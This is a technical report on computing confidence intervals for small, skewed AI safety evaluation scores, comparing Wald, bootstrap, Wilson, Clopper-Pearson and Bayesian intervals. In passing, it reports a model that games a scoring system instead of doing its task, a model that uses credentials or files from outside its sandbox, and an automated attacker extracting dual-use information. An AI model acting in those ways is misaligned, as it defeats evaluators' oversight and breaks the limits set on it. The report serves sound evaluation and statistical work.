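# Uncertainty intervals for skewed AI evaluation scores at small sample sizes

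## Skewed scores, small samples and what a confidence interval claims

An AI evaluation is a set of prompts, questions or tasks given to an AI model, together with a rule for scoring what the model does. Developers and outside testers use evaluations to estimate how capable a model is and how often it does harm. They usually report a single figure, such as a refusal rate of 98%, but a different set of prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a confidence interval, which is a range around the result calculated from the scores. The interval is wider when the choice of prompts could more easily have changed the result.

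The common methods for computing confidence intervals work best with large samples, or with scores that spread evenly around their average. Safety evaluations often have neither. They may have only a few dozen items, because good items are expensive to write and grade. Their scores also tend to be skewed, because most responses are harmless and a few are very bad.

### Items, scores and estimands

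An *item* is one prompt, question or task, and each item receives one *score*. The *estimand* is the quantity the interval is meant to contain. In this report, it is usually the mean score over all the items from which the evaluators drew their sample. When every score is 0 or 1, the mean is a proportion, so a rate of harmful outputs is also a mean.

The estimand depends on the conditions under which a model is tested, as well as on the model itself. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a system card (the technical report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. On harmful requests made in a single message, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time when testers reached it directly, with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model). The rate was 99.53% on the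 company's consumer website, which adds a system prompt. These rates estimate different quantities, so a confidence interval for one does not apply to the other.

The phrase "all the items that the evaluators could have drawn" is partly a fiction, because experts write the prompts or adapt them from patterns in real use rather than drawing them from an existing pool. The population is whatever the same people would have produced if they had continued in the same way. The calculation has to assume this population, since without one there is nothing for a sample to misrepresent.

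### Three shapes of score

Many safety scores are yes-or-no, with very few yeses. For example, the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. Anthropic reports that the attacker extracted useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the others. If each attacker success is scored as 1 and each failure as 0, the data are two ones and 198 zeros.

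Other evaluations use grades, which cluster at the bottom of the scale. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5.2 on an exercise in which expert teams wrote biology reports with the model's help. Graders marked the reports for feasibility out of 10, and no report to date had scored above 3. High scores on such a scale matter most for safety, and the sample contains none.

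Capability scores can have a long tail even when few of them are zero. Suppose each of 20 tasks is scored by the working time it would save a skilled person. If 19 tasks save ten minutes each and one saves 16 hours, the mean saving is 57.5 minutes, which is far from the saving on any single task, and the 16-hour task accounts for 83% of the total.

All of these distributions have positive *skewness*: their long tail is on the right. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation:

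skewness = [ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)³ ] / [ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]^(3/2)

Here n is the number of items, xᵢ the score of item i and x̄ the mean score. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation, so the deviations of symmetrical scores cancel out and the skewness is 0. Cubing also gives large deviations much more weight, so one extreme score can determine almost the whole value. Dividing by the cubed standard deviation removes the unit of measurement, so the skewness of severity grades can be compared with that of times in minutes. The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, is markedly lopsided and has a skewness of 2.

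### Two running examples

Two small invented data sets recur throughout.

The *refusal test* has 50 prompts, each scored 1 if the model's output was harmful and 0 if it was not. One output was harmful, so the observed rate is 2% and the scores have a skewness of about 6.9. In a variant of the test, no output was harmful, so the observed rate is 0%. All the scores are then equal, so their standard deviation is 0 and their skewness is undefined.

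The *severity test* has 40 prompts, and each response is graded from 0 (harmless) to 10 (worst). Thirty-six responses scored 0, and the other four scored 1, 2, 3 and 10. The mean is 16/40 = 0.4. The sample standard deviation, dividing by n − 1, is 1.66, and the sample skewness is about 5.1. The response graded 10 accounts for 62.5% of the total score, 86% of the summed squared deviations and 98% of the summed cubed deviations. If the evaluators had replaced that response's prompt with one that drew a harmless response, the mean would have been 0.15.

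### The standard interval

The *standard error* of a mean is the standard deviation of the sample mean across many repeats of the evaluation, each with fresh items. Evaluators run the evaluation only once, so they estimate the standard error from that run's scores as s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation. For the severity test this gives 1.66/√40, or 0.26 points on the grading scale. For the refusal test with one harmful output it gives 0.14/√50, or two percentage points.

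The *standard interval* is the sample mean plus or minus a multiple of that standard error:

x̄ ± t × s/√n

For a 95% interval based on the normal distribution, the multiple is 1.96. Because s is an estimate, Student's t distribution gives a slightly larger multiple, which is 2.26 for ten items and 2.02 for 40, and approaches 1.96 as n grows. For the severity test, the interval is 0.40 ± 0.53, or −0.13 to 0.93, although the scale has no negative grades. When the scores are 0 or 1, the standard error is usually written √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed proportion of 1s. The interval that uses this standard error and the multiple 1.96 is called the *Wald interval*.

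The justification is the central limit theorem. If scores are independent, come from the same distribution and have a finite variance, then the mean of a large enough number of them is approximately normally distributed, whatever the shape of the individual scores' distribution. The theorem does not include a minimum sample size, and skewed scores can require far more than a few dozen.

The square root in the formula makes precision expensive. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items.

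### The percentile bootstrap

A bootstrap replaces the formula with computation. Evaluators cannot draw fresh items from the population, so they draw from the sample instead and observe how much the result moves. For the *percentile bootstrap* of a mean the steps are these:

1. From the n scores, draw n scores at random with replacement, so that some items come up more than once and others not at all.
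2. Calculate the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat both steps a large number of times, B.
4. Sort the B means and take their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

In the severity test, one resample might contain the 10 twice, the 3 once and 37 zeros, for a mean of 0.575. Another might leave out the 10, include the 1 once and the 2 twice, and have a mean of 0.125. The same steps work for a median or any other statistic, with only the calculation in step 2 changing.

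The method is common in work on language models. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes a software tool for running large evaluations and gives an example of the method with 1,000 resamples. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000, but warns that the number of resamples affects only how precisely the two percentiles are estimated. The sample size is still the number of items, which is 45 in one of that paper's evaluation sets, and resampling those 45 scores 10,000 times adds no new information.

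### Nominal level, coverage and width

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval is its *nominal level*, the share of intervals that should contain the estimand. *Coverage* is the share that actually contain it when the evaluation is repeated many times, with new items and a new interval each time. Coverage below the nominal level is called *under-coverage*, and it leaves readers who trust the stated level more confident than the data warrant.

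Coverage is a property of the method, not of any single interval. Suppose the true mean severity, over all prompts the evaluators could have written, is 0.6. The interval from −0.13 to 0.93 contains it. A second team writes its own 40 prompts and happens to get no score above 2, with 37 zeros, two scores of 1 and one of 2. The same formula gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, which misses the true mean. Once the scores are in, each interval either contains 0.6 or does not, so the 95% is not the probability that a particular interval is right. It describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true mean when many teams repeat the process.

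A range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value is a 95% *credible interval*, not a 95% confidence interval. Credible intervals come from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior distribution (a statement of which values were plausible before the data came in) and updates it using the data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), where "CLT" stands for the central limit theorem, explains the difference and then judges both kinds of interval by how often they contain the true value under repetition.

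Researchers can't observe coverage in a real evaluation because they don't know the true value, so they measure it in simulations where they choose that value. In each of their experiments, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values for a model's underlying performance, generated 200 data sets for each value at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and counted how many intervals contained the true value. In their simplest setting, nominal 95% standard intervals from 100 yes-or-no items had a coverage of 92.5%. These intervals missed the true value 7.5% of the time, which is 1.5 times the intended 5%.

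That figure is an average over success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. A method can do well on average but badly at the rates that matter for safety, which tend to lie near the ends of the range. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines coverage at a given true proportion, as the share of intervals that contain that proportion across many samples. This definition is more informative for rare harms because it gives the coverage at a specific true rate, such as 2%.

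An interval should be judged by its *width*, the distance between its two ends, as well as its coverage. A range from 0% to 100% contains every possible rate but is useless. Of two methods with adequate coverage, the one with narrower intervals is better. Narrow intervals are not an advantage if the method under-covers, though they will look like one in a table of results.

### What the interval leaves out

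These intervals cover very little beyond the error that comes from drawing one set of items rather than another. If each item is run once, they also cover some of the randomness in the model's output, since the same prompt can get a harmless reply one day and a harmful one the next.

A confidence interval based on the sampled items does not account for grading errors. If a human or model grader misses one harmful output in five and never raises a false alarm, the expected result is four fifths of the true rate, and adding items only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Graders can also be too strict. Anthropic's system card describes the grading of single-turn harmful requests as deliberately conservative, and notes that many of the responses marked as failures actively discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have produced a higher harmless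 rate from the same responses, and the printed margin of ± 0.73 points does not allow for that. The system card also warns repeatedly that results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to the evaluations, and the margin does not reflect those changes either.

Prompts that do not resemble real use are a further problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how far language models' results depend on the wording of prompts, states that its bootstrap intervals quantify sampling variability given the chosen corpus, and do not cover how the statistic would behave with other models, data sets or families of prompts. For safety testing, the uncertainty left out may well be larger than the sampling variability. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued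 in a paper of November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, where a user can change the context or rephrase a request over many turns. Even a perfectly calibrated interval for the refusal rate on single prompts would not measure that behaviour.

### How small evaluations are, and what their authors report

Older benchmarks for language models often have thousands of questions. Newer, more specialised ones are much smaller, largely because of cost. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that took an estimated $2 million to produce. Their other examples are SWE-bench Verified, with 500 programming problems; FrontierMath, with around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some containing fewer than three problems; MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions; LiveBench, with an average of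 55 questions per task; and the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 questions. They also analyse a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. Developers report results by category and each category needs its own interval, so the number of questions per category often matters more than the total.

Safety evaluations from 2026 fall in the same range. The table lists several from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The results are for the model without the consumer website's system prompt.

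| Evaluation | Items | Result | Margin printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests to a coding agent | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | 90.3% refused | none |
| Malicious computer-use tasks | 112 | 85.71% refused | none |
| Harmful election-related prompts | 300 | 99.67% harmless | ± 0.66 points |
| Benign election-related prompts | 300 | 0% refused | none |
| Gray Swan's attacks on code with known flaws | 24 scenarios | no working exploit | none |

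Ten runs of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the coding evaluation is closer in size to 61 independent items than to 610. The same holds for the card's test of influence operations, which has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Studies with human participants are smaller still. In the Mythos 5.2 trials that thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have completed the task in the time allowed without the model.

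Outside testers work with similar numbers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the assigned task 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. One scenario in 25 would be 4%, so the figure must come from repeated runs or fractional scores within scenarios. Either way, it is based on only 25 distinct scenarios.

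Some safety tests are much larger. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios. In 3.1% of them, the model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. That is more than 50 events, compared with one in the refusal test.

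Bowyer and colleagues found in 2025 that benchmark authors rarely quantified statistical uncertainty, and that those who did mostly relied on the central limit theorem. Anthropic's card of September 2026 is better but uneven. It gives margins for many rates but none for the coding and computer-use evaluations, although the captions note that the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error. A standard interval for the 112 computer-use tasks would be roughly ± 6.5 points, which helps in judging the eight-point lead of the next model in the table. Anthropic also uses margins to interpret changes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error".

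The margins in the card appear to come from the standard interval formula, with a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. One failure in 300 prompts gives a score of 99.67% and a margin of ± 0.66 points, which matches the card. Two refusals in 300 give a margin of ± 0.93 points, which the card prints for another model. The interval around 99.67% extends up to 100.33%.

These tables give no margin for rates of exactly 0% or 100%. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm on the consumer website, Anthropic reports an appropriate-response rate of 94% ± 7% for Fable 5.1 and 100%, with no margin, for the older Fable 5. The two models' other margins in that table are about what 50 independent conversations would produce. If that is the sample size, Fable 5's perfect score matches the variant of the refusal test with no harmful output, where all the scores are equal, s is 0, and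 the standard formula returns a margin of zero.

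## Intervals for the rate of rare harmful outputs

A margin of error of zero after 50 harmless responses is the extreme case of a problem that affects every low rate of harm. When the true rate is 1% or 2%, a test of 50 prompts nearly always produces zero to three harmful outputs. An interval method for such a test is in effect a short list of ranges, one for each possible count. The method's coverage is the probability of getting a count whose range contains the true rate.

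That probability can be worked out without simulation. If the prompts are independent and each has probability p of drawing a harmful output, the number X of harmful outputs among n prompts follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. All coverage figures below for tests of 50 prompts come from this formula, except those attributed to a simulation.

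### One harmful output in 50

The Wald interval is p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For the refusal test, with z = 1.96, it is 2% ± 3.9 points, or −1.9% to 5.9%. It comes from the large-sample Wald test, which measures the distance between a candidate rate and p̂ in estimated standard errors. The interval contains every rate within 1.96 standard errors of p̂. Its weakness is that the standard error is calculated from p̂, so a sample that happens to contain few harmful outputs produces both a low estimate and a small standard error.

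The percentile bootstrap interval for a yes-or-no score can be calculated exactly. If one of 50 items is harmful, each of the 50 draws in a resample has a 1 in 50 chance of picking it, so the number of harmful items in a resample is binomial with p = 2%. A resample contains none with probability 36.4%, one with 37.2%, two with 18.6% and three with 6.1%. The cumulative probability first passes 97.5% at three, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 6% (3/50).

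The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, keeps Wald's idea but calculates the standard error at the candidate rate p instead of at p̂. Its ends are the two solutions of

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic equation in p, and solving it gives

(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For the refusal test, the interval is 0.35% to 10.5%. A candidate rate of 10% shows why the upper end is so much higher than Wald's. If the true rate were 10%, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 4.2 points, and an observed rate of 2% would be 1.9 standard errors below it, which is not unusual. Wald's formula uses a standard error of 2.0 points, which puts 10% four standard errors from the observed rate.

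The midpoint of the Wilson interval is (X + z²/2)/(n + z²). Since z² is close to 4, this is roughly the rate after adding two harmful and two harmless outputs to the data. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed in 1998 to put that adjusted rate, p̃, and the adjusted sample size, ñ = n + z², into Wald's formula:

p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ)

The *Agresti-Coull interval* is easier to remember than Wilson's and always contains it. It can still include impossible values. For the refusal test, it runs from −0.6% to 11.5%, and evaluators would raise the lower limit to 0.

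Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson dropped the normal approximation in 1934 and worked from the binomial distribution itself. The lower end of the *Clopper-Pearson interval* is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, has a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, has that probability. With one harmful output in 50, the two equations are

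1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025 for the lower end

(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ = 0.025 for the upper end

and the solutions are 0.05% and 10.65%. The interval leaves out the true rate only when the count falls in one of two tails, and neither tail has a probability above 2.5%. Coverage is therefore at least 95% for every true rate and every sample size, provided that the items are independent.

The upper end of the interval matters most for a safety claim. With one harmful output in 50, the Wald and bootstrap intervals both end at about 6%. But if the true rate were 8%, one in 12 evaluations of that size would have at most one harmful output, so this result is weak evidence against a rate of 8%.

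### No harmful output in 50

In the variant of the refusal test, every bootstrap resample consists of 50 zeros, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. More resamples do not help, and neither does BCa, which shifts the percentiles to allow for bias and skewness, because all the percentiles are 0. Taken literally, these intervals would mean that the model never produces a harmful output.

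The consequence for coverage is simple. If the true rate is 1%, the probability that 50 prompts show no harm is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. In all of those evaluations the interval is the point 0 and misses the true rate. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 39.5%, however well the method does in the remaining evaluations. In general the ceiling is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 prompts, the coverage of these intervals can be at most 63.6% at a true rate of 2%, and at most 4.9% at a true rate of 0.1%. They cannot reach their nominal 95% coverage if the true rate is below 5.8%. For 95% coverage to be possible at a true rate of 1%, the evaluation needs at least 299 prompts.

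The Wald interval's coverage can still be poor above that number. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports its coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 items, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The interval's upper limit for a sample with one event is about 2.96/n, which drops below 0.5% at 592 items. The interval then misses the true rate for samples with one event, which make up 15% of all samples, as it already did for samples with none. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 items and falls to 85.2% at 954, when the upper limit for two events also drops below the true rate.

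Many textbooks allow the Wald interval when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues showed that, even as the sample grows without limit, the worst coverage is at most 87.5% under the first rule and 92.6% under the second. Evaluators can't check either rule, because they don't know p. Using the observed rate p̂ in place of p does not help, because coverage is calculated over all the samples that might have occurred, including those that would have failed the check.

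For two-sided intervals, these errors come partly from skewness but more from discreteness. The count is always a whole number, so coverage jumps whenever the true rate enters or leaves the interval for one of the possible counts. For one-sided limits, skewness can be the larger source of error.

### Exact upper limits and the rule of three

The Clopper-Pearson method gives a usable answer when no harm appears. The lower end is 0, and the upper end is the rate at which 50 harmless outputs in a row have a probability of 2.5%:

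(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 7.1%

This is the two-sided limit, which reserves the other 2.5% for errors in the opposite direction. Evaluators who only want to know how high the rate could be can put the whole 5% on one side:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

The ceiling on the Wald interval's coverage also reaches 95% at this rate, because both calculations find the rate at which a sample has a 5% chance of containing no harmful outputs.

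The one-sided limit has a well-known approximation. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This approximation, 3/n, is called the *rule of three*. It gives 6% for 50 prompts and always slightly overstates the exact limit. The corresponding two-sided approximation is 3.7/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, and restricted it to samples of more than 30. The error is small at 30, where the rule gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%, but larger at ten, where the rule gives 30% and the exact limit is 25.9%.

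The rule helps readers interpret published results with no failures. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports no refusals on 300 benign election prompts, which is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 1%. Gray Swan produced no working exploit in 24 scenarios, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 11.7% by the exact formula. If Fable 5's perfect score on conversations about self-harm rests on 50 conversations, the two-sided interval for its failure rate extends to 7.1%. The rule also gives the size of test needed for a claim. Evaluators need about 300 prompts with no harmful output to put the upper limit at 1%, and about 3,000 to put it at 0.1%.

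An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that combining several limits from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. Suppose an evaluation covers three categories of harm with 50 prompts each, and none draws a harmful output. The upper limit for each category is 6%, so the average of the limits is also 6%. But if the true rates in the three categories averaged more than 2%, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in all 150 prompts would be below 5%. The right limit for the average rate is therefore 2%, and evaluators should calculate it from the pooled prompts instead of averaging the separate limits.

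### Beta-Bernoulli intervals

For a Bayesian credible interval, the convenient prior for the true rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which describes a quantity between 0 and 1 and has the mean a/(a + b). If the prior is Beta(a, b) and X of n outputs are harmful, the updated distribution is

Beta(a + X, b + n − X)

The Beta-Bernoulli model gives the rate of harmful outputs a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior and treats each yes-or-no score as a draw from a Bernoulli distribution. The prior has the same effect as adding *a* harmful and *b* harmless outputs to the data. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the updated distribution are the ends of an equal-tailed 95% credible interval.

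The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before the test. Its mean is 50%, which is an odd starting point for the harm rate of a model trained to refuse. After one harmful output in 50, the posterior mean is 2/52, or 3.8%, and the interval is 0.48% to 10.4%. The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), also has a mean of 50%, but it adds only half an output of each kind to the data and puts more weight near 0% and 100%. It gives a 6.4% chance to rates below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. With the same test result, the posterior mean is 2.9% and the interval is 0.22% to 9.0%.

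The choice of prior matters more when no harmful outputs appear. The uniform prior then gives an interval of 0.05% to 7.0%, while the Jeffreys interval has an upper end of 4.9%. Brown and colleagues set the lower end of the Jeffreys interval to 0 in this case. Without this adjustment, an equal-tailed interval always excludes the lowest rates, so its coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches zero.

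These intervals are closely related to the Clopper-Pearson interval, which runs from the 2.5th percentile of Beta(X, n − X + 1) to the 97.5th percentile of Beta(X + 1, n − X). In effect, Clopper-Pearson adds one harmless output when calculating the lower end and one harmful output when calculating the upper end, which widens the interval. The Jeffreys prior instead adds half an output of each kind when calculating both ends. Brown and colleagues showed that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval and closely approximates the result of a well-known correction for Clopper-Pearson's excess width.

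### What two simulation studies found

Bowyer and colleagues compared five of these methods on independent yes-or-no items: the standard interval, a percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and the uniform-prior credible interval. They drew the true rates and data sets as described earlier and tried 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%. The standard interval and the bootstrap under-covered, and at equal actual coverage they were wider than the better methods. The coverage of Wilson and the credible interval stayed close to nominal even with few items, while Clopper-Pearson over-covered.

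The failures also appear in real results. One benchmark has 20 questions and requires a model to spell words with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some standard intervals for its scores extended past 0% or 100%, and others had zero width. The same happened with the 15 questions of a 2025 mathematics competition.

The main experiment favours the credible interval, though, because its true rates came from the same uniform distribution used as the prior. This guarantees that credible intervals have their nominal coverage on average. An appendix keeps the uniform prior but draws the true rates from three other distributions, with means of 50%, 83% and 17%. The credible intervals were then too wide, but the problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew.

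These experiments provide little evidence about rare harms. Under a uniform distribution, only about two of the 100 true rates fall below 2%. The distribution with a mean of 17% almost never produces a rate below 5%. The appendix also reports tests at fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 simulated data sets each. Since all five methods treat successes and failures alike, the 95% success rate is equivalent to a 5% harm rate, the lowest fixed rate tested.

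Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, studied fixed rates throughout. The application is a program that sorts texts into categories, with performance measured against human labels. The simulations used 10 to 250 independent texts and success rates from 50% to 95%. At 95%, the results for the standard methods were very poor:

| Texts | Wald coverage | Percentile bootstrap coverage | Ceiling from perfect scores |
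|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 38.1% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 66% | 66% | 64.2% |

The last column is the ceiling on coverage, 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The simulated values are within two points of it, which is consistent with simulation error, so samples with a perfect score account for nearly all of the shortfall in coverage. BCa did better than the percentile bootstrap, but at this rate of harmful outputs its coverage was still unreliable below 75 texts.

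The alternatives did much better. Wilson's lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 texts and a success rate of 95%. Agresti-Coull's coverage never fell below 92.5%, and Clopper-Pearson's stayed at or above the nominal level, as the method guarantees. Anglin recommends Agresti-Coull as the default because it is simple and covers well.

Small samples are easy to overlook when measuring *recall*, the share of truly positive texts that a program finds, because only the positive texts count toward the sample size. If a monitor for harmful outputs checks 1,000 conversations and 20 are harmful, its recall is estimated from those 20.

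#### A bootstrap with added outcomes

Anglin also proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. The analyst then draws resamples of n + 2 items and takes the usual percentiles. The refusal test becomes 52 items with two harmful outputs, and the interval becomes 0 to 9.6%. If the original data contain no harmful outputs, the artificial one still appears in many resamples, so the interval is 0 to 5.8% instead of a single point.

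In the simulations, this *pseudo-count bootstrap* had acceptable coverage at every sample size and success rate. Adding two of each outcome pulled the interval too far towards 50% in some settings, so Anglin prefers adding one. The method has little advantage over a formula for a simple rate, but it is more useful for measures that have no standard formula, such as the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that are truly positive). In Anglin's simulations of F1 scores with 10% of texts positive, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts. The pseudo-count version, which added one artificial item to each cell of the table of right and wrong classifications, was almost always at 95%.

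### Coverage at rates below 5%

Neither study examines rates below 5% on their own, so the recommended methods need a separate check there. The table gives the exact coverage of nominal 95% intervals from 50 independent prompts at three low true rates, along with the intervals for the two versions of the refusal test. The bootstrap figures hold when there are enough resamples for the percentiles to stabilize.

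| Method | 1 harmful in 50 | 0 harmful in 50 | True rate 0.3% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0 only | 13.9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 6% | 0 only | 13.9% | 39.3% | 63.5% |
| Wilson | 0.35% to 10.5% | 0 to 7.1% | 86.1% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Agresti-Coull | −0.6% to 11.5% | −1.4% to 8.5% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.05% to 10.65% | 0 to 7.1% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
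| Uniform prior | 0.48% to 10.4% | 0.05% to 7.0% | 86.1% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Jeffreys | 0.22% to 9.0% | 0 to 4.9% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | 0 to 9.6% | 0 to 5.8% | above 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The same coverage values recur because only a few counts are likely. At a true rate of 1%, 60.5% of evaluations show no harmful outputs, 30.6% show one and 7.6% show two. A method whose ranges contain 1% only for counts of zero and one has 91.1% coverage. If its range for two also contains 1%, coverage rises to 98.6%. A method that assigns a fixed range to each count therefore cannot have exactly 95% coverage at this rate if its ranges for zero and one contain 1%.

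Wilson and the uniform prior, the two methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, miss the true rate too often when harmful outputs are rare. With one harmful output in 50 prompts, Wilson's interval starts at 0.35%. If the true rate is 0.3%, the interval contains it only when the test shows no harmful outputs, so it misses in 14% of evaluations. With more prompts, the same problem occurs at a lower true rate. Brown and colleagues showed that at a true rate of 0.1765/n, where n is the number of prompts, Wilson's coverage tends to 83.8% as n grows. That rate is just below the lower end of the interval for a single harmful output.

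In all of these misses, the whole interval lies above the true rate. They will not falsely reassure a developer who uses the interval to show that harm is rare, but they matter when someone uses the lower end to argue that harm is more frequent than a stated threshold. If a developer has promised a rate of at most 0.3% and the true rate is exactly 0.3%, one test in seven will appear to show a breach.

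Brown and colleagues modify the Wilson interval for the lowest counts. For a single event, they replace its lower end with λ/n, where e^(−λ) = 0.95, so λ is 0.051. With 50 prompts, the interval then starts at 0.10%, and when the true rate is 0.3%, it misses that rate 1% of the time instead of 14%.

The uniform-prior interval also has zero coverage when the true rate is below 0.05%, because its lower end is 0.05% when the test finds no harmful outputs and higher otherwise. Evaluators can avoid this by setting the lower end to 0 when no harmful outputs appear, as in the Jeffreys interval.

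The Jeffreys interval does well in all three columns and is narrower than the others, but it is less reliable when the true rate is slightly higher. When a test finds no harmful outputs, the interval's upper limit is 4.9%. If the true rate is 5%, then 7.7% of evaluations find no harmful outputs, and their intervals are too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. The modified version that Brown and colleagues describe raises this upper limit to 7.1%, the same as Clopper-Pearson, and also sets the lower limit to 0 when the test finds one harmful output.

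Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 items and Agresti-Coull for larger samples. Their objection is reasonable across the whole range of rates, where the extra width gives more coverage than requested, but for rare harms the extra width is small. With one harmful output in 50, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 10.6 percentage points wide and Wilson's is 10.1, and after a test with no harmful outputs their upper ends are practically equal. Agresti-Coull is the widest of the three. In a companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that Agresti-Coull is always the longest of the intervals they compared, and that the other alternatives to Wald's interval are shorter than it except when the rate is near 0 or 1. Rare harms fall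 within that exception, so a narrow Wald interval for a harm rate is a sign of under-coverage.

A developer who wants to show that a harm rate is low can therefore use the Clopper-Pearson upper limit with little downside. Because its coverage is guaranteed, readers don't have to ask at which true rates it falls short. The Wilson interval is a reasonable choice for a large table of rates, many of them far from 0% and 100%, where average accuracy matters more than the worst case.

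No interval formula makes up for a small test. Anglin calculates that, at a true rate of 5%, an Agresti-Coull interval requires 314 items to extend 2.5 percentage points either side of its centre, and the pseudo-count bootstrap requires 297.

### Priors based on earlier evidence

Evaluators often have relevant information that a uniform or Jeffreys prior leaves out. If earlier tests of similar models found harm rates of around 1%, an evaluator could use the prior Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%. After 50 harmless outputs, the updated distribution is Beta(1, 149). Its one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.0%, about a third of the exact limit of 5.8%.

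*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using informative priors. Supposedly neutral priors can produce different limits when no events have been observed, as the limits of 7.0% and 4.9% show. The paper also warns that a cautious upper limit can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. A company that enters 5.8% for every untested risk may spend its effort on the risks with the fewest tests instead of those most likely to cause harm. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" and using the whole posterior distribution to make the decision.

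Bowyer and colleagues are more wary of informative priors. Such a prior narrows the interval, but getting the best coverage and width requires knowing the true distribution of rates, and evaluators rarely know it. Critics can also call any choice of prior arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars.

The disagreement arises partly because people use the limit for different purposes. A company deciding whether to release a model should use its earlier test results, but a developer publishing a safety claim has to persuade readers who may not accept that the new model resembles the old ones. In the example, the prior counts for as much as 100 prompts and the new test supplies only 50, so two thirds of the weight depends on that resemblance. A developer that reports the 2.0% limit should state the prior and print the 5.8% limit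 beside it.

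## Why skewness makes the standard interval for a mean miss

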